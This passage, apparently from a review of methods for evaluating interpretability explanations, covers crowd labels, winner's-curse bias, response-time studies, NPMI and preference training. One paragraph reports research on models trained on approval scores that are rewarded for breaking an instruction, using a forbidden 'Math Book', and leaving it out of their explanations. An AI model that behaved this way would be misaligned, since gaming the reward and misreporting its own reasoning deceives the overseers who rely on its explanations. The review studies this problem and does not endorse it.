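Xie and colleagues report that this method beat both human-only and model-only assessments on real and partly simulated data. But the averaging keeps the total unchanged, so if a model rates every explanation a point too high, the corrected scores will still average a point too high. Prediction-powered inference would correct the average, but it wouldn't by itself correct how individual explanations are ranked.

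### When the human labels are wrong

Both methods treat human judgments as the standard, so neither can remove a bias that people share. Suppose the crowd calls every newt a lizard and SigLIP labels them correctly. Prediction-powered inference would count SigLIP's correct answers as errors and adjust the result to match the crowd. More human labels would make the wrong result look more precise. Xie and colleagues assume that the human consensus equals the truth plus random noise that averages to zero. If most people prefer longer explanations regardless of quality, that assumption fails and the corrected ranking will favour longer explanations too.

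Random labelling errors also cause a large bias when a concept is rare. If lizards appear in 1% of images, workers with a 23% error rate say yes to 23.5% of them, so prediction-powered inference would move the estimate from 1% to about 23.5% even if SigLIP labelled every image correctly. A majority vote of three workers would still say yes to about 14% of the images, so raw crowd labels are unsuitable for this correction.

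A small set of careful expert labels would be a better standard. In *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels*, Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg (2026) combine expert and crowd labels to measure a model's performance. They report less bias than with crowd labels alone and less variance than with expert labels alone. Meta uses the method on its production models.

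Expert labels help with questions that experts can answer, such as whether a photograph shows an Alpine ibex, but not with whether a highlighted word caused a classifier's output. A language model trained to imitate the expert would have the same limitation unless researchers also gave it measurements from inside the classifier or let it run experiments on the classifier.

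## What happens when methods are selected or trained on crowd scores?

A researcher who tests one explanation method can tolerate some random error in its crowd score, because the score is as likely to be too low as too high. But if the researcher tests 20 versions of a method and keeps the one with the highest score, that version probably came first partly by luck, so its score will be too high on average. Training a method on crowd scores repeats this selection many times, and each repetition is another chance to favour something that was scored too highly.

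### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose 20 versions of a method are equally good, and each one's average score has a standard error of 0.010, roughly that of a method on ResNet-50 in the neuron study by Oikarinen and colleagues. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so we should expect the top-scoring version to look about 0.019 better than it is. That is more than the 0.014 gap between the second-place and last-place methods on ResNet-50 with the flat prior in that study.

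In practice, some versions really are better. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard result to separate the winner's real advantage from its luck. If true quality varies between versions with a standard deviation of $s$, and the scores have a standard error of $e$, then on average

$$\text{apparent gain} = \kappa_n\sqrt{s^2+e^2}, \qquad \text{real gain} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\times\text{apparent gain}$$

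Both gains are relative to the average version. Here $\kappa_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, which is 1.87 for 20 versions and 2.51 for 100.

| Versions | Spread of true quality | Standard error | Winner's apparent gain | Winner's real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.018 |

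In the second row, scores vary as much from luck as from quality, so half of the apparent gain is real. Halving the standard error takes about four times as much data, but it removes most of the exaggeration and also leads to a better winner. Trying 100 versions instead of 20 improves the winner too, but exaggerates its score more.

If every version explains the same neurons, the standard error here should include only errors that differ between versions.

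The winner also isn't always the best version. In the second row, the true value of the best of the 20 is 0.019 above average, while the winner's is only 0.013 above. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which covers randomised experiments, distinguishes two errors: the gap between the winner's score and its true value, and the gap between that score and the true value of the best option.

Public rankings of language models have the same problem. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Two entries shared first place with 79.2%, which the researchers estimate was 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

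### Scoring the winner again

As with units matched on crowd scores, the remedy is to discard the old ratings and rate the winner again, using new workers, neurons and images. The luck that helped it win doesn't affect the new ratings, so the new score is right on average. At $2.16 to rate one explanation of one neuron, rating 20 versions on 100 neurons each costs $4,320, and rating the winner on another 100 costs $216.

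Averaging the old and new scores would keep half the bias. Hiring new workers to judge the same neurons would also leave much of it, because a version can win by suiting the particular neurons in the study. The researcher should also score the baseline on the new neurons, especially if it won an earlier comparison. A researcher who dislikes the new result and switches to the runner-up is now selecting on the new data and needs a third set.

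Hu and Tang measured how large the bias is when a system repeatedly reuses the same test questions. Language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a selection set. The final scores on that set exceeded accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

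Testing a rewrite on new questions gives an unbiased score, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice. Hu and Tang also tried choosing a rewrite on half of the selection set and accepting it only if it won on the other half. Over whole runs, this did no better than accepting whichever rewrite scored highest. Splitting the set probably made the first choice noisier, because each half contains fewer questions.

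### Preferences that raters share

More data reduces random error, but not the error from a preference that most raters share. Suppose again that the true quality of the 20 versions has a standard deviation of 0.010, but that the study is now so large that random error is negligible. The raters prefer short explanations, and this shifts the versions' scores by amounts that also have a standard deviation of 0.010 and are unrelated to quality. The winner will again look 0.026 better than average and really be 0.013 better. This time, new raters and new neurons will give 0.026 again, because the new raters have the same preference.

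Training can exploit such a preference much further than choosing among 20 versions can. It is much easier to shorten an explanation, use more familiar words or remove every "perhaps" than to make the explanation describe the model more accurately. If raters reward both kinds of change, training may mostly produce the easier kind.

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) found no preference for simple rules in almost 3,000 crowd judgments from 390 people, although machine-learning researchers often assume that people have one. In two of the four subject areas tested, people found longer rules somewhat more plausible. The paper relates this to known biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a more detailed statement to be more probable than a simpler one that it implies. Training on these ratings could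 therefore add conditions that make a rule more convincing without making it more accurate.

Research on chatbots suggests how strongly training can amplify one preference, although its raters judge replies to users, not explanations of a model. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorted human preferences into categories and trained models on one category at a time. Training on the "concise" category cut response length by 60%.

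A study can test for such preferences by changing one feature of an explanation and holding accuracy constant. For example, raters could judge short and long versions of the same explanation, or hesitant and confident versions. Adding some fluent explanations that the researcher knows are false would show how much of the score comes from style.

### Choosing models by how quickly people can use them

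It is harder to improve people's response times than their ratings just by making an explanation appealing. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) used response times to select decision trees, models that reach a prediction through a series of simple questions. They trained 500 trees to recognise poisonous mushrooms and 500 to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and considered only those that passed an accuracy threshold. Without a threshold, the quickest tree to use would be one that always gives the same answer.

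Participants saw a tree and the details of a case, and worked out what the tree would predict. Their average time over eight questions was the tree's score. After each test, a statistical model estimated the response time for every untested tree and chose the next one by the lowest value of

$$\text{estimated time} - \text{uncertainty}$$

A tree with an estimate of 22 seconds and an uncertainty of 6 would come before one with an estimate of 20 and an uncertainty of 2, because its true time has a better chance of being very short. The search ran for ten rounds on each dataset, with nine participants for the mushrooms and seven for the incomes. All of them were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in machine learning.

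Response times fell as the search went on. Practice explains little of this, since a person who repeated one quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster. The search settled on a tree with few nodes and short paths for the mushroom data, and on one that used few features for the income data. But the differences between trees were not statistically significant, and the study reports no new test of the selected trees, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

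Lage and colleagues had hoped to use MTurk, but gave up after a pilot. Workers took an average of 31.6 seconds to respond to one tree (33 workers, standard error 3.0) and 30.9 seconds to respond to another with much longer paths (24 workers, standard error 2.3), although the tree with longer paths had the slower median. Based on these figures, detecting a five-second difference with 80% power would take about 130 workers per tree. Lage and colleagues estimated that a full search at the pilot's sample sizes would cost about $1,000, so a search with that much power would cost over $4,000. In the main study, the same few people could judge every tree, which removed much of the variation.

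They also simulated what happens when researchers optimise the wrong property. They took four automatic measures of a model's simplicity, such as path length and number of features, and treated each in turn as what users need. The best model by one measure could rank very low by another. Measuring the right property on a few cases often identified a better model than measuring the wrong one precisely. This favours small studies of real use over large collections of ratings that are only loosely related to it.

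#### What slows people down

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested which kinds of complexity make a model harder to use, so that researchers would know what to penalise during training. They recruited 900 MTurk workers for six experiments, in which the models were sets of if-then rules that recommended food or medicine for imaginary aliens. The workers predicted a model's recommendation, checked a suggested one, or decided whether changing one fact would change whether a recommendation was correct.

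Introducing new concepts slowed people most, by up to about 20 seconds. Longer rule sets added about 10 seconds, and repeating the same terms added a few at most. These effects ranked in the same order for food and medicine. Earlier methods had penalised overlap between rules, which is similar to repeating terms, but repetition had little effect here. People were also slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when it was spelled out inside the rule, although the researchers had expected separate definitions to help.

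Two details limit what a researcher should optimise based on these results. Only 367 of the 900 workers remained after the exclusions, mostly because the others failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who are fairly good at logic puzzles. Workers also rated the slower tasks as harder, but Lage and colleagues warn that MTurk may have produced this match, since a worker on a fixed fee earns more per hour by finishing quickly. The match may therefore not justify using ratings in place of timings.

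Participants in Fürnkranz's study sometimes found longer rules more convincing, while longer rule sets slowed people down here. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a method trained on plausibility ratings and one trained on response times could produce rules of quite different lengths.

### When a validated score stops working

Crowd ratings are too slow for testing thousands of versions, so researchers often optimise an automatic score that has matched human judgments in the past. For topic models, the usual choice is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how often a topic's top words appear near each other in a large collection of text. For two words, it is

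$$\frac{\log\frac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i,w_j)}$$

This is 0 if the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they appear only together. Studies of older topic models had found that it correlates with human judgments.

Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, checked whether that still held for neural topic models. They reviewed 40 papers that claimed more coherent topics from such models, and none had tested the claim on people. They then tried 164 settings for each of three models, one classical and two neural, on Wikipedia and on *New York Times* articles, and kept the settings with the highest NPMI. Prolific workers judged 50 topics from each selected model, with at least 15 workers per topic. They either rated how related a topic's words were or tried to find an intruder among them.

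A neural model called D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI, and the classical model came second. The human scores showed smaller differences and no clear winner. D-VAE did better in the intruder task, and the classical model did better in the ratings. To estimate how often NPMI is misleading, the researchers repeatedly drew two random sets of topics and treated them as separate models. Depending on the text and task, between 31% and 48% of the significant differences in NPMI matched no meaningful difference in the human scores.

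Part of the explanation is that NPMI favours obscure words. One D-VAE topic consisted of financial abbreviations such as "6mo", "otc" and "qtr". It had a very high NPMI of 0.56, but people rated it only 1.6 out of 3 on average. The formula itself tends to score rarer words higher. If two words each appear in 1% of passages, and half of the passages containing one also contain the other, their NPMI is 0.74. If each appears in only 0.01% of passages, with the same overlap, it is 0.86.

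The human scores have the opposite bias. Workers said they knew the words only 70% of the time for D-VAE, compared with over 90% for the other two models. D-VAE's scores rose considerably when the researchers left out answers from people who didn't know the words. A financial analyst might find the abbreviations coherent. Training on the crowd's scores instead of NPMI would therefore push topic models towards everyday vocabulary, even for specialist users.

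Hoyle and colleagues ask whether this is a case of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They selected all the models by NPMI, so their experiment can't show whether people would have agreed with NPMI more if the models had been selected another way. Neural models may also get high NPMI scores without any selection, because many of them use word representations derived from similar co-occurrence statistics.

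### Training explanations on preferences

Some recent methods train the explainer itself. In *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one to describe an image classifier's predictions with short lists of claims, for example about a bird's features. A second network, the listener, received only the claims and predicted the classifier's answer. The researchers ranked possible explanations by whether the claims were true of the picture and whether they helped the listener, then trained the explainer to favor the higher-ranked ones. They simulated the listeners' preferences, such as for medical or everyday terms, instead of collecting them from people.

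The truth part of the score was based on the share of claims that were correct, so an explainer could get full marks by making one safe claim. When the researchers trained a version on truth alone, they had to fix the number of claims to stop its explanations from getting shorter. With 200 bird species, listeners guessed the classifier's answer from that version's explanations 13% of the time, compared with 53% when training also rewarded helpfulness.

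Forty people then identified birds from the explanations alone, and they too did better with the explanations trained to be helpful. This is evidence that the training did more than exploit the simulated listener. But the researchers chose the five species partly because the simulated listeners had done well on them, so people might gain less on other species. The training also rewards true, informative claims whether or not the classifier used the features they describe, so it improves plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

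Preference tests after training also provide evidence only of plausibility. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), experts preferred the fine-tuned model's explanations to the original model's in 24 of 30 pairs.

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) describes how training language models on approval could make their explanations of their own reasoning less honest. The explanations were scored by reward models, which are trained to predict human approval. In one test, the instructions prohibited using a "Math Book". The reward models scored correct answers above incorrect ones whether or not the explanation mentioned using the book. A model trained on those scores would therefore have an incentive to use the book and leave it out of the explanation.

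#### Training on the model's behaviour instead

Other methods replace approval with tests of the model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) changes the input to see whether a proposed explanation holds, and trains on the results. *Self-CTRL* (2026) suggests scoring a language model's explanation of itself by how well an outsider can use it to predict the model's behaviour.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe sparse autoencoder features. This explainer writes several descriptions of a feature, a second language model writes texts to fit each description, and the researchers measure how strongly those texts activate the feature. They then train the explainer to prefer the description whose texts activate the feature most over a plausible one that clearly does worse. For one feature, the standard description was about web development and programming instructions,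 and a text that fitted it did not activate the feature at all. The new description named the Dart programming language, and its text activated the feature strongly.

Such a method can also improve on its reference answers. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), some trained explainers produced feature descriptions that predicted activations better than the "gold" descriptions did. An explainer rewarded only for matching the gold descriptions would have scored lower for those improvements.

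Scores based on measured activations can also miss flaws in a description. During training, *SAEExplainer* scores a description by the highest activation that any of its texts produces. Like precision, this score may not penalise a description that is too narrow, such as "lizard" for a feature that responds to all reptiles. *SAEExplainer* also tested the finished explainer on measures that were not used in training, and the explainer beat the existing descriptions on most of them.
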